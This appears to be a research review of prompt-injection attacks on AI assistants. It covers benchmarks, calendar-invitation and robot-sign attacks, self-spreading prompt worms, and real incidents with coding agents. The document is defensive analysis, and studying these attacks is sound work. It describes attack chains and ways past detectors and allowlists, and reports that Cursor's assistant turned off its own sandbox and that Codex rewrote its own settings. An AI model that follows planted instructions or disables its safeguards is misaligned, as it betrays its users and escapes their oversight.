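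A more capable model is not necessarily harder to hijack. Sonnet 5 is less capable than Fable 5.1, but only 0.3% of Shade's attempts against it succeeded, with at least one success in 7 of 40 scenarios.

### Results from other developers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, averaged over all queries to the model. The average does not show whether the failures were concentrated in a few kinds of task. It also cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's figures, because the scenarios and attackers differ.

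TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's previous generation, had a low failure rate against attacks typed directly into the chat and a higher one against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. The second kind matters in the example home office, where the stranger attacks by e-mail.

Gray Swan's benchmark allows a closer comparison between developers. The edition in Anthropic's September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, covering coding, screen control and other tool use. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unwanted payments. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. Against most other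 models, the attacker succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time.

Gray Swan ran the tests, and Anthropic chose to publish them. Anthropic believes the other developers' models ran on their public services, with whatever safeguards those services included. Gray Swan had also selected attacks that worked on several models. Such attacks are useful for comparing models, but they may miss a wording to which one model is especially vulnerable.

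Most of the attacks that still succeeded against Fable 5.1 targeted screen control, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.0% for ordinary tool use. An assistant that does a job through a narrow tool may therefore be harder to hijack than one that does the same job by looking at the screen and clicking.

Few developers published figures in this detail. In its June comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection results for four settings and OpenAI for one, while Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. Without such figures, an owner has to rely on outside tests or the developer's general assurances.

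### Independent tests of OpenClaw and similar assistants

Developers mostly test their own models, while independent researchers have paid more attention to the software around the model, especially in OpenClaw. This open-source assistant, released in November 2025, runs on the owner's computer, where it runs commands and uses files, e-mail and online accounts. It can also extend itself by installing skills from strangers.

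*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) demonstrated several attacks on OpenClaw. In one, the assistant fetched a web page containing a planted instruction and returned the attacker's text instead of doing the user's task. In another, a malicious skill replaced a legitimate one, so a harmless request produced a result the attacker had chosen.

In a third demonstration, the researchers planted a false rule in the assistant's saved memory, and it then refused harmless requests in later sessions. In a fourth, they split an attack into steps that each looked innocent. Together, the steps built a chain of scripts that used up the computer's processing capacity and disrupted its services.

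These demonstrations show what can happen but give no success rates. The web-page attack only changed what the assistant wrote, which is much less serious than deleting a file. But the assistant had abandoned the user's task to follow a stranger's instruction, and it could have used its command line to carry out a more damaging one.

Pirch and colleagues compared four designs in May 2026. They chose the most popular project on GitHub, a site for sharing software, in each of four groups:

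- OpenClaw, which puts broad functions and ease of use first;
- IronClaw, which makes security a main aim;
- Nanobot, which keeps its code small and readable;
- NemoClaw, an Nvidia project that runs an existing assistant inside a protected environment.

Pirch and colleagues found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four assistants put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input. A small codebase is easier to inspect, and a protected environment can restrict the assistant's actions, but neither separates the two kinds of text.

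All four also enforced their file access rules at the same privilege level as the part that processed incoming text, so the rules offer little protection once an attacker controls the assistant's process. The operating system can enforce the limits from outside that process, and Pirch and colleagues found that established techniques of this kind could prevent many of the weaknesses. They also judged some functions insecure by design and warned that safe operation took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. An ordinary owner is unlikely to have that knowledge.

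Pirch and colleagues left out coding assistants, which usually run under tighter control. Feng and colleagues tested two, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, alongside the assistants OpenClaw and Hermes. Average attack success rates reached 93.9% when the attacker used several channels at once.

In the trials that produced the 93.9% figure, the attacker wrote the user's messages as well as planting text in tool results, and could adjust each message to the assistant's last reply. In the home office, this attacker would be someone who had taken over the owner's chat account, or a visitor allowed to give the assistant orders. A stranger who can only send an e-mail has far less control. The figure is good evidence that these assistants should not obey everyone who can message them, but it is a poor estimate of the risk from a malicious web page.

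### Training, marking and classifiers

Developers have three main ways to reduce the attacks' success rate without removing the assistant's tools. The first is to train the model on attacks. OpenAI uses attacks from an automated attacker called GPT-Red to teach the model to ignore planted instructions while still finishing the legitimate task. Astra's improvement to 99.79% came after OpenAI had scaled up this training. But GPT-Red also supplied the test for that result, so the figure is weaker evidence of how Astra would handle an attacker with a very different style.

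Another method is to mark untrusted text, which requires few resources but works only to the extent that the model treats marked text as data rather than instructions. Deng and colleagues class separating instructions from data as a defence that protects one point in the system, and argue that such defences fall short against multi-stage attacks.

Classifiers check a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. Their effectiveness has varied widely. In browser tests of four 2025 models, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and measured the success rate among attacks the model encountered. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

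In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences, including examples of all three methods. Testing a defence only on old attacks doesn't show whether it can withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

Developers have accepted much of that criticism. Anthropic cites the study and warns that fixed sets of attacks can create a false sense of security. It also argues that its tests are harsher than real life because the test attacker can practise on the exact scenarios and try many times, whereas a real attacker usually does not know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt.

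The reply is reasonable for an attack on one unfamiliar installation but weaker for a popular product, because an attacker can practise on a private copy. Anthropic itself points out that one hostile e-mail can go to a thousand inboxes.

Some of the "adaptive" tests were also weaker than that label suggests. In the coding test, Shade learned by attacking earlier models, and Gray Swan then ran it unchanged against the newest ones. It could use what it had learned about the scenarios but could not adapt to the new models' weaknesses. The screen-control attacker did optimise its attacks directly against the test cases. Anthropic had previously also offered outsiders rewards for attacking its newest model, but in July it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5.

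Anthropic also argues that an attack on auto mode has to get past two layers, the probes that check incoming data and the classifier that checks outgoing actions. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were independent, only 1% would pass both. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a planted sentence that reads like a normal part of the job can lead to an action that also looks normal, and both layers may miss it.

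Opus 5's zero in browsing is the best result for these combined defences. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts it with OpenAI's admission in December that the problem may never be fully solved. The result is impressive because, without the safeguards, attacks succeeded at least once in 11 of the same 129 scenarios. But if 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. The test therefore cannot rule out a small remaining risk, even for the kind of attacks it sampled.

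Attackers may also invent other kinds of attack. Anthropic explains in its September card that the attacks in the browser test were developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied to newer models. If the July test worked the same way, none of those 1,290 attempts was designed to get around auto mode in particular. The Decoder's "may have solved" is therefore premature, although attackers clearly have a harder job than they did a year earlier.

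### How often attacks happen and how far the harm goes

All these success rates assume that the assistant meets an attack. Anthropic chose its browsing scenarios to make sure of this, which is sensible because an attack that the model never sees reveals nothing about its resistance. The number of successful attacks in ordinary use depends on two more quantities:

successful attacks = attacks sent × share the assistant reads × share of those that succeed

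Laboratory tests estimate the last term, the share of attacks that succeed once an assistant reads them. If an attacker sends 100,000 e-mails, assistants read 2% of them, and 0.5% of those succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is ten. With 1,000 e-mails it is 0.1, although the success rate measured in the laboratory is the same. Only records from real use can supply the number of e-mails sent and the share that assistants read, and those records will miss attacks that nobody noticed.

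Even the last term may differ in real use. Testers choose or invent the attacks and often keep the strongest, while real attackers may send much cruder ones. A real owner may also have added tools that the tests didn't include, or switched off a safeguard that kept interrupting the work.

The verifier's score of 0 or 1 doesn't measure the size of the harm. A trial scores 1 whether the stolen password opens an unused test account or the administrator's page of a smart-home hub. Most trials also end on the computer or simulated services where they began, with no second computer that accepts the first one's login key and no storage box holding the household's only backups. In the password trial, the verifier checks nothing after the outgoing e-mail, but in a house where the same password also opens the router and the hub, the attacker could go on to log in to both.

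## Experiments with physical devices and with attacks that spread

Researchers have also studied the effects of hijacked assistants beyond the computer where an attack begins. Some gave the assistant control of windows, a boiler, vehicles or robots. Others tested how far a planted instruction would spread from one assistant to the next.

### The calendar invitation

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistant in its web and phone versions and in Google Assistant. They used their own accounts and real appliances, and reported the results to Google in February 2025. The attack on the appliances took four steps:

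1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction written into its title.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini's calendar component reads the titles and passes them to a central model, which plans the work and calls the other components.
3. The planted instruction tells the central model to wait for an ordinary word of thanks and then use the smart-home component.
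4. The victim thanks Gemini, and the window opens.

Other invitations turned on a boiler and the lights in the same way.

Google had tried to stop one component from triggering another by keeping each component's working text private and letting only the central model start components. But the central model had to receive the calendar component's answer, and the planted instruction came with it. The device action was delayed until the victim said thanks in a later turn, so the calendar component never had to start anything itself.

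The attacker needed only the victim's e-mail address if the victim's calendar added invitations automatically. Owners can limit automatic adding to known senders, but that does not keep out a former partner or a hostile colleague.

The paper presents 14 scenarios as demonstrated, but three of them rest on argument or earlier work. Besides the three attacks on appliances, Nassi and colleagues made Gemini read out abuse, advertise an investment, delete a calendar event, start a download, reveal the phone's location, stream the victim's camera through Zoom, and send out meeting titles and the subject of an e-mail. Of the scenarios that rest on argument or earlier work, phishing would reuse the advertising technique, and a self-spreading attack would combine the e-mail theft with new messages to the victim's contacts. The third is disinformation, which another researcher had already planted in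 Gemini's saved memory. The experiments show that a stranger could open the window, but Nassi and colleagues give no success rates, so it is unclear how often an attempt would work.

The researchers rated each risk by combining its impact with its likelihood. Impact was the worst of four scores, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. Likelihood was the average of six scores from 0 to 3, covering equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the victim must do. Their description of the window attack corresponds to scores of 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, which average 2.5. They called anything from 2.4 upwards "very likely". The label therefore means the attack is easy to launch, and it does not measure how often Gemini would follow the attacker's instructions.

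Nassi and colleagues rated ten of the 14 scenarios as high risk or worse. Four were critical: opening the window, streaming the camera, stealing e-mails and the self-spreading attack. They rated opening the window as critical because of the privacy risk, since someone could photograph the occupant. They rated the risk of burglary one level lower.

They then rated the risks again, assuming Google had installed the defences they proposed. An attacker would then need specialist knowledge, a cluster of processors and months of preparation. The average likelihood score dropped to 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely", and the window attack fell from critical to medium risk. These ratings are judgements rather than test results, and one more point on any of the six scores would have left the window attack at high risk.

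Google made several changes before the paper appeared. Gemini now asks the user to confirm sensitive operations, including control of devices. Google also improved its removal of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out planted instructions. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences worked, but gave no figures. For a window or a lock, the confirmation is the most valuable change, because the user can still stop the action after the model has started to follow the planted instruction.

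According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), the attack on Gemini lasts only as long as the assistant keeps retrieving the invitation from the calendar. Deleting the invitation should therefore end the attack, unless the assistant has already saved the instruction to its notes.

### Robots that read signs

RoboPAIR is an automated method for getting a robot's language model to accept forbidden commands. According to *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026), it succeeded every time in its tests, but those tests used only five trials. A method that works 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in 20. RoboPAIR also gave its text directly to the robot's model, which a passer-by usually can't do.

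A passer-by can try to give a robot instructions by holding up a sign in view of its camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested printed signs on a small robotic vehicle whose camera images went to a language model that can also interpret pictures. They parked another vehicle in its path, so the correct decision was to stop, and placed a sign on or beside the obstacle telling the robot to drive on. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the order to proceed, so the scores measure decisions based on camera images, not collisions.

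Burbano and colleagues also simulated a drone that had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. The debris-covered roof had a sign labeling it safe.

In Dorzhiev's simulation, a wheeled robot had orders to go to one zone, while a label directed it to another. In a separate test, Dorzhiev replaced the robot's distance sensor readings with false ones.

| Equipment | Basis of the result | Attack success rate |
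|---|---|---|
| Real vehicle with GPT-4o | Camera images | 87.8% with the sign on the obstacle, 92.5% beside it; 4.3% wrong decisions without a sign |
| Real vehicle with InternVL | Camera images | 54.3% on the obstacle, 42.1% beside it; 17.4% wrong decisions without a sign |
| Simulated drone | Repeated flights | 92% landed on the debris; none did without the sign |
| Simulated wheeled robot, misleading label | 100 runs for each of three wordings on each of five models | 0% to 100%, depending on model and wording |
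| Simulated wheeled robot, false distance readings | 30 runs for each of three patterns on one model | 100% |

In one explanation, GPT-4o identified the obstacle as a collision risk but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to go. InternVL followed the signs less often but made more mistakes without them. Burbano and colleagues think that attacks on GPT-4o carried over better to new images because it reads text better, which would mean that this kind of attack works better on more capable models.

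Software can make a sign more effective by trying different wording and colours on photographs of each scene. In an image test of drone landings with GPT-4o, plain black-and-white signs succeeded 25.5% of the time, while signs with both wording and colours tuned succeeded 72.75% of the time. The tuned signs worked almost as well on images that were not used for tuning, so an attacker can prepare a sign in advance and reuse it.

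Dorzhiev's results depended more on which model was tested than on its size. The largest Llama model and the smallest model in the test both obeyed all three wordings every time. Two other models always resisted one wording and always obeyed the other two. Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs for a stable estimate, but the runs in this test repeated the same text at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical. They therefore measure precisely how the models respond to these three wordings, but give a poor idea of how a model would handle a fourth.

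Dorzhiev also built a filter that stopped every known attack wording and let all 20 harmless commands through. Reworded attacks got past it in 58 of 570 trials (10.2%). All 58 came from two of the 19 new wordings, one of which worked every time, so an attacker who tried each wording once would almost certainly have succeeded.

An attacker needs access to the robot's internal network to send the false distance readings, and Dorzhiev acknowledges that someone with that access could drive the motors directly. Faking an obstacle is harder to spot, though, because the robot's log shows it stopping for something its sensor detected, and a monitor that checks only the motor commands finds nothing wrong.

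Two further tests moved real machines. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026), researchers typed a false description of the room into a humanoid robot's planning model, bypassing the robot's camera, and the robot left its set route and walked towards a computer. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) also bypasses the camera when it tests text on notices and appliance labels. It treats its success rates as an upper bound because a robot reading a real notice would misread some of the words.

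*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two demonstrations with a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. In one, words in a nearby artwork made the arm refuse a legitimate job. In the other, the arm tried to box a toy despite a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. A rule to ignore all writing in view would prevent the first mistake but guarantee the second. GPT-4o has to judge which writing concerns its task, as an assistant does when handling e-mail.

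Applying any of these rates to a laboratory instrument or an industrial controller would be a guess. The planted text would come through other channels, such as a work order or a sample label, and the harm would also depend on whether the machine had a physical interlock to block dangerous commands.

### How an instruction copies itself

A self-replicating prompt is a planted instruction that also orders the assistant to pass it on. In the example home office, it would go through this cycle:

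1. The assistant reads an e-mail that contains the instruction.
2. It obeys, perhaps by collecting private data.
3. It copies the instruction into a reply or into a document in the shared folder.
4. Another assistant reads the copy, and the cycle starts again.

An assistant is "infected" once it carries the instruction and passes it on, and each step from one assistant to the next is a "hop".

Attackers have long used stolen credentials or software flaws to move between machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) presents a worm (a program that spreads copies of itself) that automates this, using a language model to work out how to break into each new machine. The worm needs a way in, but it can infect machines that don't run an assistant. A self-replicating prompt needs no password, but it spreads only if an assistant reads it. Deleting the second computer's login key would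 hinder an intruder who controls the desktop, but it would not stop an e-mail carrying such a prompt.

In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated self-replicating prompts in an experiment they named Morris II, after an internet worm of 1988. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) summarises the attack: an e-mail assistant retrieves a message containing the prompt, leaks data and forwards the prompt to the next assistant. According to IBM's Indonesian explainer, *Peneliti mengembangkan 'worm' AI berbahaya yang menargetkan sistem AI generatif*, the researchers tested text and image versions with ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA. The researchers worked in a controlled environment and did not test e-mail assistants available to the public.

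Lee and Tiwari called their version Prompt Infection. The instruction spreads among assistants that exchange messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how each recipient passes the attack to the others it deals with. Assistants that share a job are easy targets because each one is meant to act on what the others write. A third experiment from 2024, Agent Smith, started with one hostile image in the memory of a single assistant in a simulated population of up to a million. The image spread to almost all the assistants through conversations in pairs.

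### Newer tests on networks of assistants

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, ran 2,250 trials with OpenClaw. They set up several separate installations on one machine and connected them through a simulated chat channel. A script infected the first assistant, and the attack then ran without human help. The malicious prompt was designed to be copied into the file of standing instructions that OpenClaw loads whenever it starts.

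A trial counted as a success only if the instruction entered that file, its harmful part ran after a restart, and the newly infected assistant then included the instruction in its answer to a harmless message. This happened in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. Recommending that the assistant install a malicious skill worked most often, succeeding 82% of the time, compared with 55% for sending the text directly and 51% for sending a link to a web page.

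Infected assistants succeeded more often when they could try again. Each could make three attempts on a target, with up to eight exchanges per attempt. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate was 54% on the first attempt and 78% with retries. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the 63% figure is weak evidence about assistants built on those developers' models.

Zhang and colleagues also let 90 chains run for up to five hops. Chains that used a skill averaged 4.8 hops and those that used a web link averaged 4.1, because every assistant received the same file. The average fell to 3.0 when each model had to write the instruction out again. The wording gradually became weaker, for example when an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a colleague.

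Attackers can prepare for such losses. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) used an automated search to find wordings of an instruction that still work after an assistant summarises them. They tested three assistant frameworks, whose names they withheld while the makers worked on fixes. The instruction travelled three hops in each framework and also crossed from one framework to another. Nobody had to do anything after the first message, because these assistants wake up on a schedule and reread their list of tasks. Zha and Wang report most results only as achieved or not achieved, so their tests are good evidence that such spread is possible but do not show how often it would succeed.

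An attacker can also prevent losses by keeping the full text of the instruction on an outside server. In the main experiments of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), infected assistants with shared memory could fetch a fresh copy from such a server. Without the server, a single infected assistant still led to the full infection of 21% of the network, so an outbound allowlist that blocked the server would have slowed this attack without stopping it. Most of the losses occurred because assistants left the instruction out of what they wrote, not because they reworded it. The test without a server used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

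*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports the same behaviour in OpenAI's own tests, where the company's automated attacker produced instructions that simulated assistants copied into their e-mails and files. OpenAI disclosed this in September 2026. It said it had seen no effect outside the simulation, and it plans to train future models to resist self-copying instructions.

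The clearest case of a spreading attack in a commercial product involves Microsoft Copilot in Word. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes how Håkon Måløy hid an instruction in a document as tiny white text on a white background. Readers can't see the text, but Copilot reads it without its colour and size. If someone uses the document as a source for a new one, Copilot carries out the instruction and copies it into the new file. Microsoft confirmed the problem in March, and two attempts to fix it failed. The problem remained when Måløy published his findings after 144 days.

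### What spread requires and what stops it

An instruction spreads fastest when assistants read new material automatically. The Word attack spreads only when a person reuses an infected document, whereas an assistant that checks its messages on a schedule can pass an instruction on within minutes, even at night.

To spread, an attack also needs an assistant that has permission to send messages or to write somewhere another assistant reads. The receiving assistant has to be similar enough to follow the instruction and pass it on, but it need not be the same product, as the spread between frameworks showed. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt their attack to Hermes, another open-source assistant, because its scanner blocked the original harmful commands every time. The adapted version succeeded in 57% of trials.

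Removing the permission to send is the most dependable way to stop the spread. When Zha and Wang switched off messaging in one framework, the instruction stayed in the infected assistant's files but did not spread. When they switched off file writing and left messaging on, it still spread but no longer survived a restart. In the home office, the permission to save to the shared folder has to be removed too. An owner who still wants the assistant to send messages can require approval for each one, as long as someone reads the drafts.

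Zhang and colleagues tested two of OpenClaw's built-in limits with four of their models: a list of permitted commands, and a sandbox that discarded every file change when the session ended.

| Stage | No added limit | List of permitted commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction enters the settings file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Its harmful part runs | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Assistant passes it on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

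The list of permitted commands blocked the harm on the infected computer, but the assistant kept infecting others, because OpenClaw writes files and sends messages without using the command line. The list therefore gives the computer's owner a false sense of safety, since they would see no damage and have little reason to look for a problem.

The sandbox stopped this attack completely, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is the only built-in control that breaks the cycle. This holds for attacks that must save themselves in the settings file before they can spread. But Zha and Wang's instruction spread even without file writing, so a sandboxed assistant that can still send messages could forward an instruction within a single session.

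Written rules were much less effective. Zhang and colleagues added increasingly strict security advice to the assistant's standing instructions, and the strictest version reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. When the infected file contained both the rule and the attack, the model often followed the attack because it gave more concrete steps.

Zha and Wang propose a stricter arrangement. Once an assistant has read untrusted text, the runtime blocks it from sending messages, changing its memory or running powerful tools until a separate check clears it. The runtime also stops the assistant from rereading any file that such text may have influenced. They prove that no planted instruction can complete the cycle, provided the runtime catches every read and labels every affected file correctly. In their tests, the arrangement blocked all the attacks and ordinary work continued. It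 seems poorly suited to an assistant whose main job is to read and answer strangers' e-mail, unless a person approves the answers.

### From a test network to the open internet

Researchers borrow a measure from epidemiology to judge whether an infection will grow. In its simplest form, as *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives it, the reproduction number is:

*R*₀ = *d* × *q*

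Here *d* is the number of assistants that an infected assistant passes material to before someone cleans it, and *q* is the probability that a recipient becomes infected. The infection can keep growing if *R*₀ is above 1 and dies out if *R*₀ is below 1. If *q* is 40%, *R*₀ is 2 with five contacts and 0.8 with two. At 0.8, an outbreak reaches only about five assistants on average, including the first.

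Laboratory tests measure *q*, but *d* depends on how people set up their assistants. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats *R*₀ as something to estimate for each deployment rather than infer from a one-step test. The value of *q* can also change as an attack spreads, because an instruction that easily infects its first target may be too garbled to infect the fifth. *Mind Viruses* (2026) measures *q* hop by hop through pairs of assistants, and counts a target as infected only if its saved files contain both the idea and directions likely to make the target spread it further.

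Zhang and colleagues projected their results onto 40,000 OpenClaw installations. They assumed that each assistant contacts five others per round and that owners clean 5% of the infected installations per round. Even with the most resistant model, about 95% of installations end up infected. If owners clean half of the infected installations each round, the figure falls to 37%. With the average infection rate, one contact per round and the same 50% cleaning, the outbreak dies out. The high infection figures depend heavily on the assumption of five contacts per round.

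The projection also assumes that every contact is another OpenClaw assistant with equal exposure. On real channels, people may notice a strange request to change a settings file, the model has other messages to attend to, and platforms may shorten or filter messages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these differences, which would tend to make real spread slower than projected.

Outbreaks could start more easily in an uneven network, where a few assistants act as hubs with very many contacts. The infection rate needed for an outbreak then falls towards zero, as *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out. The networks in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had no hubs this pronounced, and their layout made little difference to the spread. On the internet, a popular skill, a company-wide mailing assistant or a shared memory could act as a hub. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*,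 an organisation cannot see an infection approaching through another organisation's assistants.

How long an outbreak lasts would depend partly on who can repair the software. Google could change Gemini for all its users at once. Microsoft could do the same with Copilot, but two repairs failed. An OpenClaw owner would have to find and clean the infected settings file. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the instruction was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials.

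## Reported hijackings, exposed installations and what users connect

Laboratory tests don't show how often real attackers try to hijack AI assistants or what people have connected to them, and the public record on both is patchy. In most published cases, researchers attack their own accounts or machines as a demonstration. Others describe traps that real attackers have set, with no known victim. Only a few describe an attack on a computer that somebody was using for everyday work.

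### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported one of these attacks. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes how a coding assistant on a customer's computer tried to install a malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Forever's software stopped the installation. The instruction to install it came from a text file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. Programmers put files with this name in a project to tell an assistant how to work on it, and OpenAI's Codex follows them in any trusted folder.

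The attacker and the target were real, but the attack failed at the last step. Nobody knows how the file got into the Downloads folder. A web page could have put it there, because a page can start a download without a click and common browsers save files to Downloads without asking where to put them, as Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* explains. This route is plausible, but Forever has not shown that the attacker used it.

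Forever then tried the attack on its own machines, mostly with a harmless command that opened a calculator. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and ran the command before starting the user's task, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). The settings apply to the whole computer, so every later session would also run the attacker's command, whichever folder the user opened.

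Anthropic's Claude Code was harder to fool. Forever wrote a different file for it, which presented a settings change as part of a company's internal network. The change sent the assistant's traffic and the user's login token to a server that Forever controlled. The token was enough to take over the account. Claude Code made the change in about half the tests.

These rates are far higher than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI report for planted instructions, probably because the text reaches the model differently. The developers' tests mostly hide it in web pages, e-mails and other tool results, which the models are trained to treat as untrusted, while an instruction file is presented to the model as guidance from the owner. A low success rate in one channel therefore doesn't show that the rate will be low in another.

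Forever's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, because an assistant that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. This understates the developers' responsibility, because the runtime could stop the model from changing its own settings, or ask the owner before loading an unfamiliar instruction file. For now, Forever advises users not to start a coding assistant in the Downloads folder and to read any instruction file they did not write.

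An attacker also used the same kind of file in a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies. According to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, which reports on research by the security company Check Point, Claude Code at first refused to help. The attacker then put instructions for security testing in its instruction file, and all later sessions followed them. This was misuse rather than a hijacking, because the assistant was the attacker's own.

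### Other signs of attacks in real use

The evidence for a more damaging case is weaker because it is second-hand. FixVibeCode's blog post *Your AI Coding Agent Downloaded Malware and You Let It* relays a report from the security company Field Effect about a developer who copied a legitimate-looking project from the internet. The project's configuration led the coding assistant to download and run AMOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords. The attack stole credentials less than two minutes after the first download. If the account is accurate, this attack succeeded on a working machine.

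Another possible case involves an assistant that a company runs for its customers. The CyberSec Guru, a small news site, claims in *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026) that hackers used Meta's AI to get past two-factor login and hijack valuable Instagram accounts. A report from a small site is weak evidence for such a serious claim.

There is better evidence that assistants inside large companies install code from strangers. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes an experiment with llms.txt files, which websites publish as guides for language models. Researchers collected 8,265 of these files and found 120 that pointed to software packages or web domains nobody had registered. Anyone could register those names, so the researchers registered a handful and put test packages there. When run, the packages did nothing except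 contact the researchers' server.

Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the researchers, followed by a few dozen more at other large companies and start-ups. Claude, Codex and Hermes were involved, according to records of which program had started each installation. The demonstration ran on other people's working machines, with whatever access and safeguards their owners had given them. Its success rate is unknown because the researchers heard only from machines that ran a package, and not from those where an assistant read the files and installed nothing.

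*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make assistants send cryptocurrency payments. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file for a coding tool, packaged as a programming test and linked to an attacker that Google was already tracking. Security scanners missed the file for several days. Both cases show that attackers are deliberately trying to exploit these tools, but neither shows that anyone lost money or data.

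### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

PromptArmor, a security company, planted an instruction in a single e-mail and asked the assistant built into Superhuman, an e-mail application, to summarise recent mail. The assistant submitted the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to a Google form that PromptArmor controlled. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly.

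The application restricted where its assistant could load images from, but the permitted addresses included Google's document site. Willison points out in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that Google Forms runs on the same site and stores any data included in the address of a request, so an attempt to load an "image" could fill in a form. In *The Summer of Johann*, he lists a similar weakness in Codex among the flaws of August 2025. Codex's outbound allowlist covered part of Microsoft's cloud where anybody can rent a server. An allowlist offers little protection if an attacker can receive data at one of the permitted addresses.

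Manus, a general-purpose assistant that can connect to Gmail, had a detector for planted instructions. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports how researchers at Salt Labs got around it. The detector caught their first e-mail, but the warning showed that Manus had already begun to follow the instruction. The researchers then sent a short program in an obscure notation that uses very few different characters. Manus decoded and ran the program before warning the user.

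The program was a harmless test and ran on Manus's servers, not on the user's computer. Salt Labs showed that an outsider could run code where the assistant works, but did not show that the outsider could empty a connected mailbox. The researchers reported the flaw through Meta's reward programme, and the method no longer works. An earlier demonstration, Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, used a planted instruction to make Manus open its work machine to the public internet without needing anyone's confirmation.

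Two flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's free toolkit for building assistants, show how a planted instruction can cause an assistant's tool to run an attacker's code. Microsoft (2026) published both, with demonstrations by its own researchers and no known victims. In one, a test assistant searched a list of hotels. When a user asked about Paris, the model passed "Paris" to the search tool, which inserted it into a line of code and ran that line. A planted instruction could make the model pass a fragment of code instead of a city name, much as an attacker submits database code to a website in SQL injection.

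The toolkit checked for such fragments with a list of forbidden terms, but the researchers found terms the list missed and started a program on the computer running the assistant. Microsoft's fix relies mainly on a list of permitted operations, the approach Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975. The flaw affected only assistants that used one type of search with its default settings.

The other flaw let an attacker bypass a sandbox. The assistant could run code in an isolated cloud environment, and helper functions moved files between that environment and the real computer. A developer had accidentally made the download function available to the model, and the function did not check where it saved files. An attacker could plant one instruction that made the assistant write a harmful program in the sandbox and download it to the folder of programs that Windows starts when the user signs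 in. The attack used a tool the assistant already had and did not break the isolation itself. Microsoft removed the model's access to the function and added a check on file locations.

Installing an update does not show whether someone had already exploited the flaw, so Microsoft advises owners to search their records for suspicious programs and connections from when they ran a vulnerable version.

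Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes further problems in coding assistants with built-in web browsers. Forever tested five products. In Cursor, a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button. The assistant read the command and asked for permission to run it, which the user could give just by pressing Enter. When the sandbox blocked the command, the assistant switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack did not work every time. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October.

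In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a web page saved inside a project could read files elsewhere on the disk once the user clicked a link to it. Forever's test page collected SSH keys, which in the example home office would give access to the second computer. Codex and VS Code still had no fix as of 29 October.

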